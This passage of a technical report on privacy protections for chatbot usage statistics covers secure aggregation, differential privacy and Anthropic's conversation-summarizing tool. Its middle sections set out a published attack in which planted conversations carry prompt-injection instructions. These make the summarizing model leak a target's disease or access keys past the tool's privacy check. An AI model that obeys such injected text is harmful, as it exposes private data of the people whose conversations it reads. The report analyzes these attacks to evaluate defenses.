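Utilities want totals that include every home, and the comparison protocol of Kursawe and colleagues assumes that each one sends a value. But oversight of chatbots often concerns events that almost never appear in a conversation. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts to 560,000 people. A regulator interested in attempts to build weapons might be looking for one conversation in a million.

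Rare labels are harder to protect even if nobody cheats. Suppose a label applies to one conversation in 10,000, and the servers publish the total for a batch of 1,000. An observer knows that the batch includes one conversation by a user, Anna, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it carries the label. If the total is 0, the observer learns that it doesn't. If the total is 1, the observer's estimate rises to 91%, because a batch this small is unlikely to contain a labeled conversation by anyone else.

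Bayes' rule gives the size of the jump. Write $N$ for the number of conversations in the batch, $T$ for the published total and $p$ for the share of conversations that normally carry the label. If the other conversations are independent of Anna's, the observer's odds are multiplied by

$$\frac{T(1-p)}{(N-T)\,p}.$$

For a rare label, this is roughly the published total divided by the expected total. In the example, the published total is 1 and the expected total is 0.1, so even odds become about ten to one.

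With a common label, the observer may learn nothing about Anna from the total. For example, if 30% of conversations are about homework and a batch of 1,000 has a total of 300, the factor is exactly 1.

A minimum batch size is therefore a poor guide to privacy unless it accounts for the label's rarity. With a million conversations and a label that applies to one in 10,000, the expected total is 100. A published total of 110 would raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to about 52%. For a label that applies to one in a million, the same protection would require 100 million conversations. Splitting the count by state or by week makes the problem worse, because many of the totals will be 0 or 1.

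### Ninety-nine planted records

Certified meters ensure that each home contributes one reading. Kursawe and colleagues suggest keeping a tamper-evident list of each group's members, which participants can check for fake meters. This is feasible for meters because each belongs to an address that somebody can visit.

Chatbot accounts are much easier to fake than smart meters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot, Claude. The companies wanted training data for their own models and weren't trying to distort usage statistics, but a determined party could plant records on the same scale.

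Suppose that the servers release a total once they have 100 reports, and an attacker wants to know the label of Anna's conversation. The attacker plants 99 records that all have the label 0:

| | Reports | Sum of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the attacker | 99 | 0 |
| Anna | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Published total | 100 | 0 or 1 |

The published total is Anna's label. The attacker could also include 40 ones among the planted records to make them less conspicuous. The total would then be 40 or 41, depending on Anna's label.

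The cryptography has worked correctly. Every report has a valid proof, both servers are honest, and neither has seen Anna's label. The protocol hides everything except the total, but in this case the total is enough to work out her label.

The attacker has to keep other people's reports out of the batch. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe an attacker on the network who blocks every honest client except one. Geoghegan and colleagues note that in one of DAP's two ways of forming batches, the leader chooses which reports go into each batch, so a dishonest leader can pick them to suit the attack. Partial success also helps the attacker. If 990 of 1,000 records are planted, Anna is hidden among only ten real conversations.

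The attacker also needs to know the planted labels. If users hold the logs, an altered phone can report 0. If the developer holds them, the attacker has to type real messages for the developer's classifier to label, but requests for pancake recipes will almost always get a 0 for suicidal intent.

Raising the minimum batch size only increases the number of records an attacker must plant. With a minimum of 10,000, the attacker needs 9,999 planted records. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's case averaged about 670 exchanges each, so 15 such accounts would be enough. The same weakness affects systems without secure aggregation. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on a local copy of Anthropic's conversation-summarizing system that used just enough planted chats to reach the system's minimum group size.

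A more effective defense is to count people. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest that servers keep a list of registered clients, such as the students enrolled at a university, and publish nothing until enough of them have submitted signed reports. Geoghegan and colleagues mention tokens that would let both servers check a client's identity independently. But someone must first establish that each client is a different person. If a chatbot company did this by checking passports, it would know who had written every sensitive conversation in its logs.

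### Two totals that differ by one person

Unlike a utility, researchers who study conversations rarely want one fixed sum. They may begin with all conversations about suicide, then ask about one state, one language or one age group, choosing each new question based on the previous answers.

Suppose that only one conversation from Vermont is in Icelandic. A researcher asks for two totals:

| Question | Conversations | With the warning label |
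|---|---|---|
| Vermont, all languages | 240,000 | 288 |
| Vermont, all languages except Icelandic | 239,999 | 287 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

Both totals cover far more conversations than any reasonable minimum batch size, but together they reveal that the Icelandic conversation carries the warning label. Anyone who knows the chatbot's only Icelandic-speaking user in Vermont can tell whose conversation it is.

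The two totals can come from asking the same question twice. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe an attacker who forces one client offline and waits for the next total. If everyone else's values stay the same, the difference is the missing client's value. A user could cause the same leak by deleting a conversation. Suppose a company counts its stored conversations with a particular label, and the total drops from 1,200 to 1,199 overnight. Anyone who knows that Anna's deletion was the only change learns that her deleted conversation had that label.

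In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that refusing to answer questions about small groups does not protect individual records. Their example is a database of 12 university employees that rejects any question about fewer than two people or more than ten. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database rejects a direct question about her salary. But it does give the combined salaries of the five women, $90,000, and of the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000, so Dodd must earn $15,000.

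They also found a more general method that works for any target. The attacker picks a property that divides the records into two large groups and adds the target to each group in turn. Suppose that the servers hold the regulator's 1,000,000 conversations, 1,200 of them labeled, and refuse any question about fewer than 100,000 or more than 900,000. The attacker divides the conversations into those typed on phones and those typed on computers:

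| Question | Conversations | With the warning label |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 600,000 | 700 |
| Computer | 400,000 | 500 |
| Phone, or Icelandic from Vermont | 600,001 | 701 |
| Computer, or Icelandic from Vermont | 400,000 | 500 |

The last two questions together cover every conversation once and the Icelandic one twice. Their answers add up to 1,201, one more than the total of 1,200, so the Icelandic conversation carries the label. The attacker didn't need to know what kind of device its author had used.

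The method works whenever each of the two groups is at least twice the minimum size. Denning and colleagues conclude that almost all databases can be divided this way. A minimum high enough to prevent such a division would rule out most useful questions, and they show that even a minimum that high does not guarantee security.

DAP's rules against reusing reports and batches prevent such subtraction only within a single count, and each new question is a separate count that requires new reports about the same conversations. The server operators would have to review the questions and work out whether any combination of answers singles out one person.

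Fixed groups are a poor substitute for flexible questions about conversations. Kursawe and colleagues recovered averages from fixed groups, but they made sure every group of 1,000 had at least 50 homes of each kind. If one conversation in 10,000 has the property of interest, about nine out of ten groups of 1,000 will contain none. The analyst also has to know how many of each kind are in each group. A utility may know which of its customers have solar panels, but the number of suicidal conversations in a group is what the regulator is trying to find out. Adding random noise to the totals protects against both subtraction and planted records, but makes the totals less accurate.

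### Who has to be distrusted

In metering, the cryptography hides customers' records from a large company that might pry. With chatbots, the large company often has the text already.

| | Who has the records | Who should not see them | Who may gain from a false total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart meters | Each home | The utility | Customers who steal electricity |
| Developer-held logs | The developer | The regulator and the public | The developer |
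| Deployer-held logs | Each deployer | Competitors, the developer and the regulator | The deployers |
| User-held logs | Each user's device | The company and the regulator | The company that supplies the app |

The change matters most when the developer holds the logs. The protocol cannot hide the conversations from the developer, so it can hide them only from the regulator, who needs to check them. The secrecy that smart metering uses to protect households from their utility would therefore protect the developer from inspection.

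Customers can misreport their electricity use too, but each controls only a small part of the total. In a group of 100 similar homes, a customer who reports zero use lowers the total by about 1%. When company C enters 25 instead of 925, the three deployers' total falls by 75%, from 1,200 to 300. A developer that holds all the logs can report any total.

The assumption that energy companies will follow the rules depends on their chance of getting caught. Once a false count enters a secure aggregation, outsiders have nothing to examine, so the regulator can't rely much on a company's fear of exposure.

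For electricity, the feeder meter provides an independent check on the household readings, but no instrument counts suicidal conversations independently of the log holder. Any check on the inputs therefore has to come from outside the aggregation protocol.

### When somebody has to act

A utility that finds electricity missing on a street can send an inspector from door to door, because the total narrows the search to a few dozen addresses. If a regulator learns that users sought help with a weapon in three out of a million conversations, it can't tell from the total which conversations to inspect.

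Stopping misuse requires records of individual accounts. Anthropic could have learned the size of the problem from a total of 16 million suspicious exchanges, but it could not have identified the 24,000 fraudulent accounts to close. Secure aggregation removes the link between a label and an account by design. A developer that wants to ban dangerous users therefore needs a second system that examines individual conversations, and aggregation then protects privacy only against outsiders.

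Some responses don't need such a link. The chatbot can show a crisis line to a user in distress during the conversation, without telling anyone else, and a health agency deciding how many counselors to fund needs only the total.

### Where the comparison with meters holds

The comparison works well when the labels are few, common and coarse. Suppose a regulator publishes the national shares of conversations about homework, programming, travel and cooking once a year. Everyone agrees on the list in advance, so what gets summed is nearly as fixed as it is for a utility. Each label applies to many thousands of conversations, and learning that one of Anna's was about cooking would do her little harm. Attacks using planted records or subtraction would still work, but few people would bother with them. Companies also have less reason to falsify the share of cooking questions than their rate of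 suicidal conversations. The comparison weakens as the labels become more sensitive. Stein and colleagues want governments to track uses that include therapy, which may be a common label but could harm people if it were linked to them.

The smart-meter comparison also works fairly well when only deployers hold the text. Like the utility, the developer and the regulator want a total of records they do not have. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe a similar case, in which several organizations compute a statistic over all their customers without showing one another the data. A regulator can keep a list of licensed companies and accept one count from each, just as each home has one meter. Faking a licensed company is much harder than opening a chatbot account. If the regulator asks for the same yearly count over the same list, the assumption of a fixed sum also holds.

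Such a group needs more members than the three in the example, where any two companies can work out the third's count by combining what they know. It also lacks the certified devices that make household readings believable by signing them. Each deployer instead chooses and runs its own classifier.

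## Anthropic Insights: conversation summaries without a formal privacy guarantee

The main working example of outside access to chatbot statistics, Anthropic Insights, uses no multiparty computation. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reads a sample of conversations and describes in general terms what people were doing. The company introduced the tool as Clio in December 2024 and gave it its current name on August 24, 2026, according to a note on the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Two days later, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described a pilot in which three outside research groups had used the tool for their own studies.

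Anthropic already holds the text of these logs. The tool hides it from analysts, whether they work for Anthropic or a university. A small number of authorized employees can still read conversations for purposes such as enforcing the company's rules.

### From conversations to clusters

Most of the methods described so far count labels that somebody chose in advance. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, wanted to discover uses and harms that nobody had thought to look for. Their tool works in five steps:

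1. **Questions.** A small Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for. Anthropic calls each question a *facet*. The model's instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. **Clustering.** Another model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm then groups the answers into clusters.
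3. **Minimum size.** The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
4. **Summaries.** A larger Claude model reads 50 answers from each cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
5. **Privacy check.** Claude rates each description from 1 (could identify a person or a small group) to 5 (entirely general). The tool removes clusters with a rating of 1 or 2.

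The analyst sees each cluster's title, description and share of conversations. If a question has fixed answers, such as "low," "medium" and "high," the tool simply counts them.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that all this would cost $49 for 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, or roughly $490 for a million. By the earlier estimate, labeling a million texts half as long with multiparty computation would cost about $1.4 million, even with a much smaller model.

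The tool offers no mathematical limit on what its output can reveal. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions, so they used several imperfect safeguards in sequence and measured the result. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Claude found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the answers from the first step, and none of the final descriptions. To test Claude as a judge, they inserted invented private details into about half of a set of real cluster descriptions. Claude classified 98% of the 1,237 examples correctly. Such tests measure how the safeguards perform on typical data, while differential privacy limits the risk for every record, including unusual ones that someone deliberately targets.

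Anthropic also uses the tool to find people who break its rules. In this mode, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorized staff can trace clusters back to accounts. Staff used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

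### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic chose three groups it already knew: a language-technology laboratory at Stanford, a psychology laboratory at Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the work from February onward. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them to the tool. The groups first tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the results with the text. After a final revision and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from April and May 2026 and none from business customers.

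Anthropic's staff then read every cluster description before passing it on. They removed or edited the following shares:

| Partner | Source of the conversations | Clusters removed or edited | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai, the chatbot | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code, a programming tool | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic told the researchers why it had changed each cluster. It kept most descriptions of misuse but removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic changed only a small share of the clusters, but a regulator may be particularly interested in those. A team at Anthropic made the final decision on what to share.

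The contracts let Anthropic review the researchers' work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Outside those grounds, the researchers could publish what they liked, including results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of the tool. It also released the exact outputs that the groups had received.

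*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), from the Stanford group, found that people directed the work in 72% of conversations. When something went wrong, they tried to fix it 78.7% of the time. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results depend on Claude's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI, so METR compared such guesses with known times from an earlier study and found a correlation.

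Anthropic found that the pilot was slow by the standards of an AI company and took a lot of staff time, because every study needed help with its design, a legal review and people to read the output. Computing was a minor part of the problem. Anthropic is still deciding whether it can support more studies.

### Questions that distort the answers

The researchers' biggest difficulty was wording their questions. Claude answers every question about every conversation, even if the conversation contains nothing relevant. In an example Anthropic invented, the question is about users' attitudes to running. Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting still, and report that they dislike running. If researchers ask what the chatbot did wrong and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every conversation.

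Other features of the tool exaggerate problems further. The instructions for naming clusters favor clear descriptions of harmful behavior, and Claude tends to mention even minor faults when asked about harms, so ordinary legal guidance can end up in a cluster called "uncredentialed legal advice." Anthropic therefore warns against using the cluster descriptions to measure how common a harm is.

Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. Outside researchers could not do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. The trial on WildChat was meant to replace these revisions, but WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's logs. According to Anthropic, some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, and nobody could read the conversations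 to find the errors. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's poor wording had distorted them.

Cluster sizes are also unreliable. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and one topic may be spread over several of them. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but the tool puts each conversation in only one cluster. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters only to explore what each category contains.

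Rare categories are difficult to measure even then. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, Anthropic used the tool to analyze 250,000 conversations from one week. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 0.51% of conversations in the United States were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% were requests that broke the company's election rules. If the smaller figure comes directly from this sample, it represents at most about five conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 50,000 harmless conversations would produce that many through errors alone.

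### The privacy audit and a count that subtraction reveals

Before publishing the pilot data, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to break its privacy protections. The testers had two weeks to work with the cluster descriptions and received $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description contained phrases typical of that project. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

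Anthropic also gave the testers a *threat model*, a document that sets out which attackers a system should withstand and what counts as a successful attack. The published version, which Anthropic has since updated, lists four harms:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person;
- learning something about a small, recognizable group, such as one religious congregation;
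- exposing an organization's secrets, such as an unannounced product.

The imagined attacker is a competent outsider who knows how the tool works, has everything Anthropic publishes, and can search the web and use the best AI models. An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster's possible users to one person. Narrowing them to twenty people matters little if the cluster is about swimming, but much more if it is about ending a relationship.

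The document also describes a weakness in hiding small counts. Suppose a question sorts the 100 conversations in a cluster by how frustrated the user was, and the tool withholds any category with too few users:

| Frustration | Published share | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 70 |
| Medium | 29% | 29 |
| High | Withheld | 1, by subtraction |

Unlike the subtraction attacks described earlier, this attack needs only one set of published figures. It works because every conversation must fall into one of the three categories. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, an attacker could infer from the same rounded percentages only that between 0 and 20 were in the withheld category.

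Anthropic considers a recovered count harmful only if it leads to one of the four harms. This is reasonable for the example, since knowing that one person in a hundred was very frustrated doesn't reveal who it was. But withholding a category doesn't reliably hide its count, and the risk grows if an attacker already knows who some of the other people are.

### An attack with 49 planted conversations

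The Imperial testers worked from the tool's finished results. Annamalai and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who adds conversations before the tool runs. They attacked a local copy built from the tool's published instructions, not Anthropic's live system.

The attacker wants to know which disease a particular person has mentioned to the chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a friend, and has a list of diseases to choose from. The attacker also knows which AI models the tool uses and its minimum cluster size, which was 50 in the tests.

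The planted conversations resemble the target's conversation closely enough to land in the same cluster. They also contain hidden instructions that make the summarizing model include the medical history it finds there. Inserting such instructions into text that an AI model will read is known as *prompt injection*. To protect privacy, the tool drops any cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, so the attacker plants 49. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the tool publishes a description, which reveals that the target's conversation is present and may name the disease.

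For ethical reasons, Annamalai and colleagues did not target real patients. They generated 100 medical conversations from a synthetic database covering 47 diseases and placed each among 1,000 real WildChat conversations. They ran the tool with four families of AI models. An AI model that knew only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly 22% of the time. The attacks did better:

| Models running the tool | Correct with a simple text search | Correct when an AI model reads the summaries | Share of targets for which a cautious attacker gives an answer | Share of those answers that are correct |
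|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

In the first two columns of results, the attacker guesses whenever the summaries don't help. The cautious attacker answers only if a published summary names a disease and matches what the attacker knows about the target. The "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract comes from Qwen. With Claude, which Anthropic uses, the cautious attacker learned the disease of only 17% of the targets, but could be almost certain of each answer.

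In another set of tests, the attack extracted diseases from 163 clusters across the four model families. The built-in privacy check flagged none of them and gave more than half of them its top rating of 5. This is consistent with the 98% accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues measured, because their test examples contained details such as names and addresses. A model that reads one description by itself rates an age, a gender and a disease as harmless, but an attacker who already knows the target's age and gender learns the disease.

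A disguised version of the attack makes the summary look like a harmless request for help with a research paper. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the disguised version extracted the disease from 25% of targets with Claude, compared with 26% for the undisguised version. About 15% of the disguised summaries contained an age, gender or symptom that a reviewer might notice. In a test with invented programming requests, the attack also recovered secret access keys from 56% of conversations.

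The attack succeeded much less often in larger samples. With Claude and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker learned the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% is a rough estimate because there were only 100 targets. The attacker's answers were still all correct at 100,000 conversations. In a large sample, the tool is less likely to put the planted conversations and the target's in the same cluster. The rate might be even lower in the pilot, which used samples of 250,000.

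### Leaks without an attacker

A summary can also expose private details by quoting them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and inserted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, into about 60% of them. A simple program grouped the conversations and described each cluster by quoting typical examples. The descriptions exposed at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained them (96.2%), although only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared, about one per cluster.

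Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically removed anything that looked like an email address, phone number or planted string. This cut the measured leaks to zero and the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. Because the filter was designed to match the planted strings, the zero is weak evidence that it would stop other leaks. Mehta acknowledges that such filters miss identifying descriptions in ordinary words, which Annamalai and colleagues exploited.

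The 96.2% figure is weak evidence about Anthropic Insights, because its models are instructed to generalize, while Mehta's program was designed to quote users. The experiment does show that a minimum cluster size cannot protect privacy if the description repeats one person's words. For example, the description of a cluster of a thousand conversations could still include someone's email address.

### How practical the attack is

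Anthropic considers it possible for an attacker to plant conversations, but far too difficult to be worth the gain. It publishes the period a study covers only after the study, so an outsider does not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers will ask. Planted conversations would then have to be selected in a random sample from a very large number of conversations, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

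Random sampling is the most serious obstacle for an attacker. If a study samples one in every 1,000 conversations, an attacker who wants 49 planted conversations in the sample has to plant about 49,000. The target's own conversation still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, no matter how many the attacker plants.

The attack also weakens if too many planted conversations end up in the cluster. The model that writes the description reads only 50 conversations from the cluster, so with 1,000 planted ones, the chance that the target's is among those it reads is about 5%. Annamalai and colleagues accept that such conditions lower the average success rate, but stress that a few people would still be exposed and that a privacy system should protect everyone.

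They also argue that wider access makes attacks more attractive and easier. A researcher who designs a study knows its questions in advance and could plant conversations or tell an acquaintance what to plant. Anthropic's threat model covers outsiders who plant conversations and dishonest researchers who try to misuse a study's design, but not a researcher who does both. Testing the questions on WildChat would not reveal such a plan, because the planted conversations would appear only in the real data.

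Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as evidence that mass planting is feasible. The report covers campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, like those that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since strengthened its defenses, and early evidence in its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that the copiers now obtain 90 to 99% less data. That figure measures how much useful material they get, which may differ from how many conversations they can plant.

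The Imperial audit suggests that the pilot's results are hard to trace to individuals, at least for a skilled team that has two weeks and hasn't planted any conversations. An attack on those results is also unlikely because the conversations date from April and May, months before the public heard of the pilot. Annamalai and colleagues show that one attack can defeat all the automated safeguards at once if its conversations reach the sample, but they don't show that this has happened or how often it would work on the live system.

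Anthropic can make the attack harder by keeping its samples unpredictable and raising the minimum number of users, but without a formal guarantee it cannot put a limit on the remaining risk. The attack was less reliable when Annamalai and colleagues tried it on Urania, a similar system with differential privacy, but Urania's summaries are also less informative.

### What secure aggregation would have changed

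Secure aggregation can add up numbers but can't produce a written description of a cluster. To use it, Anthropic would first have had to replace the written summaries with counts over a fixed list of labels. That change would have prevented the worst leaks, since a count cannot contain an email address or an access key, however an attacker words the planted conversations. Anthropic could make this change without cryptography, and its tool already counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. But it would no longer be able to discover uses that nobody had listed.

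Even with fixed labels, an attacker can still plant records to isolate one person's label, as in Anna's case. Annamalai and colleagues make this point about OpenAI's system, which assigns conversations to predefined categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Splitting the labels between two servers would not prevent this attack, nor would it stop anyone from recovering the withheld count in the frustration example.

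Badly worded questions would have been even harder to detect with secure aggregation. Anthropic became suspicious of Oxford's question because the cluster descriptions looked wrong. A secure aggregation would have returned a few totals, which can look plausible even if the question made no sense.

Secure aggregation would be more useful in a study of several companies than in a study of Anthropic alone, since Anthropic already has the text of its conversations. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all asked the same multiple-choice questions about their logs, they could publish a combined result without showing one another their figures. Tamkin and colleagues mention competition as one reason companies keep usage data to themselves, and publishing only a combined total would partly remove that reason.

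## Adding noise to protect single conversations

Planted records and subtraction both work because changing one label changes an exact total by 1. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a published result, and it stops both attacks by requiring random noise in the total. The noise also makes the statistic less accurate and can make it useless for rare events.

### How much noise a count needs

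The standard method for counts is the *Laplace mechanism*. It adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The probability density of drawing $z$ is

$$f(z) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the total. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$. If the privacy unit is one conversation and every label is 0 or 1, $\Delta$ is 1. An epsilon of 0.1 then gives a $b$ of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14.

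Suppose the regulator publishes 1,193. If the true total is 1,200, the noise was −7, and if the true total is 1,201, the noise was −8. The densities at these values are proportional to $e^{-0.7}$ and $e^{-0.8}$, so the first is $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11, times the second. No published figure can produce a larger ratio, because the two totals differ by only 1. Differential privacy requires this limit on the ratio.

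The attack with 99 planted records now fails. The published total might be −6 or 17 instead of 0 or 1. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's conversation carries the label can raise that belief to at most 52.5%. In the Vermont example, the totals of 288 and 287 each get their own noise, so their difference has a standard deviation of 20, which hides the one Icelandic conversation.

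The noise is typically the same size for every count, so it distorts small counts proportionally more. In 95% of cases it changes a count by no more than 30. A true count of 1,000 will therefore usually appear as a figure between 970 and 1,030, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but a true count of 5 will usually appear as a figure between −25 and 35, from which the regulator can learn almost nothing. The regulator can replace negative figures with zero without weakening privacy, but averages over many small counts will then be too high.

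### One conversation or everything a user wrote

A person who had 50 conversations in the year can change the total by 50. To protect all of that person's conversations together at the same epsilon of 0.1, the regulator must set the sensitivity to 50, which raises the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to about 707.

A *contribution limit* reduces the noise by counting at most a fixed number of conversations from each user. Suppose 900 users have one labeled conversation each and 100 users have ten each, for a total of 1,900 conversations.

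| Limit per user | Count before noise | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 14 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 141 |
| 50 | 1,900 | 707 |

A limit of 3 leaves out 700 conversations, a much larger error than the noise it avoids. A limit of 10 leaves out none, but the analyst can't look at the data to find this out, because a limit chosen that way could reveal something about the heaviest users. With a limit of 1, the count is the number of users with at least one labeled conversation, which is how OpenAI's weekly estimate counts users. If OpenAI published its figure of about 1.2 million with an epsilon of 0.1 for each user, the noise would change it by about 14.

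Limits can also apply to several categories at once. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) adds up one user's contributions across all categories and scales them down if the sum exceeds a fixed bound. With a bound of 1, a reviewer who wrote 40 reviews about product quality and 10 about delivery adds 0.8 to one category and 0.2 to the other. The noise is then no larger than for a single review, but heavy users count for less than they would without the limit.

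To limit how much each user contributes, someone has to know which conversations belong to the same user. A phone can limit its own reports, and a log holder can limit those from each account. But the three deployers cannot easily recognize a person who uses all three apps. That person could contribute up to three times the limit, so the epsilon for their whole history would be 0.3 instead of 0.1.

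### A budget for repeated questions

Noise averages out if the regulator answers the same question repeatedly with fresh noise. After 400 answers, the standard deviation of their average is 0.7, and a change of one conversation starts to become detectable. The epsilons add up, from 0.1 for one answer to 40 for all 400. A *privacy budget* is a limit on this sum. Once the published results have used it up, the system must stop answering questions about those records. It can still repeat an earlier answer, since that reveals nothing new.

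With a budget of 1, researchers could ask ten questions at an epsilon of 0.1 each. They could also ask a hundred at 0.01, but the noise in each answer would then have a standard deviation of 141.

Privacy losses from questions about separate sets of records do not add up. If the regulator publishes a total every week and each conversation belongs to one week, the 52 totals together have an epsilon of 0.1 for any single conversation. For a user who chats every week, they have an epsilon of 5.2, which would let an observer raise a 50% suspicion to 99.5%. If the regulator needs a yearly total, it should ask for it directly, because the noise in the sum of 52 weekly totals has a standard deviation of about 102.

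Everyone who studies the same logs has to share one privacy budget. If a deployer gives noisy counts to the regulator and exact ones to a university, anyone who sees both can ignore the noisy ones.

### Categories that nobody listed in advance

If the list of categories is fixed, the regulator can publish a noisy count for every category, including those that nobody used. When the categories come from the conversations, their names can reveal information about a person. For example, if a rare disease appears in the results, at least one person must have mentioned it.

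The usual solution is to publish a category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. This requires a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which adds a tiny number, $\delta$, to the right-hand side of the inequality. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, which describes a Google system for summarizing chatbot conversations, give a formula for the threshold $\tau$. If each conversation can contribute up to $k$ keywords, then

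$$\tau = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon'} \ln \frac{e^{\varepsilon'} + 2\delta' - 1}{(e^{\varepsilon'} + 1)\,\delta'} \right\rceil, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{k}, \quad \delta' = \frac{\delta}{k}.$$

The noise in this method never exceeds $\tau$. A keyword from a single conversation can pass only if the noise takes its largest possible value, which has a probability of at most $\delta'$. With a $\delta$ of one in a million, the formula gives these thresholds:

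| Keywords per conversation | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 14 |
| 5 | 541 | 66 |

A keyword whose true count equals the threshold passes about half the time. If 50 people mention a new scam link and each conversation contributes one keyword, an analyst using an epsilon of 0.1 will almost certainly miss it. A regulator that already knows the link can put it on a fixed list and get a noisy count of about 50.

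### Who adds the noise

If each client adds noise to its own data before sending it, it doesn't have to trust anyone else. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) defines this *local* form of differential privacy, which requires any message to be almost equally likely whatever the client's true data are. For a single yes-or-no label, the client can report the true value with a fixed probability and the opposite otherwise. With an epsilon of 0.1, it reports the true value only 52.5% of the time.

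The collector can correct for the false answers on average, but the corrected count still varies randomly. For a million conversations at an epsilon of 0.1, its standard deviation is about 10,000, so the three deployers' 1,200 conversations would be undetectable. Even at an epsilon of 1, the standard deviation is about 960. Local noise can work for common labels, since 300,000 homework conversations would still be detectable. Local noise also gives altered phones more influence over the count. At an epsilon of 0.1, the correction multiplies differences between reports by 20, so one false report can shift the estimate by 20 conversations.

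Aggregation servers can do much better by adding noise to their running totals. In the original example, server 1 might add 12 to its 769 and announce 781, and server 2 might subtract 9 from its 431 and announce 422. The announced totals sum to 1,203. If each server adds the full Laplace noise, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 14.

This extra noise protects against a server that leaves its own noise out, or adds it but later subtracts it from the published total. In either case, the other server's noise still has a standard deviation of 14, so the total keeps its epsilon of 0.1. If the two servers had instead split the noise to reach 14 together, leaving out one server's part would reduce the standard deviation to about 10, and the promised epsilon would no longer hold. Nobody would notice, because a share without noise also looks like a random number. The servers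 can avoid the extra noise by generating a single random number inside a multiparty computation, so that neither knows it, but this takes more computing and more messages.

Clients can also share the job of adding noise. In a batch of 100, each could add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, which gives the total noise a standard deviation of 14. An attacker who plants 99 of the records can leave out their noise, so that only the noise Anna added protects her.

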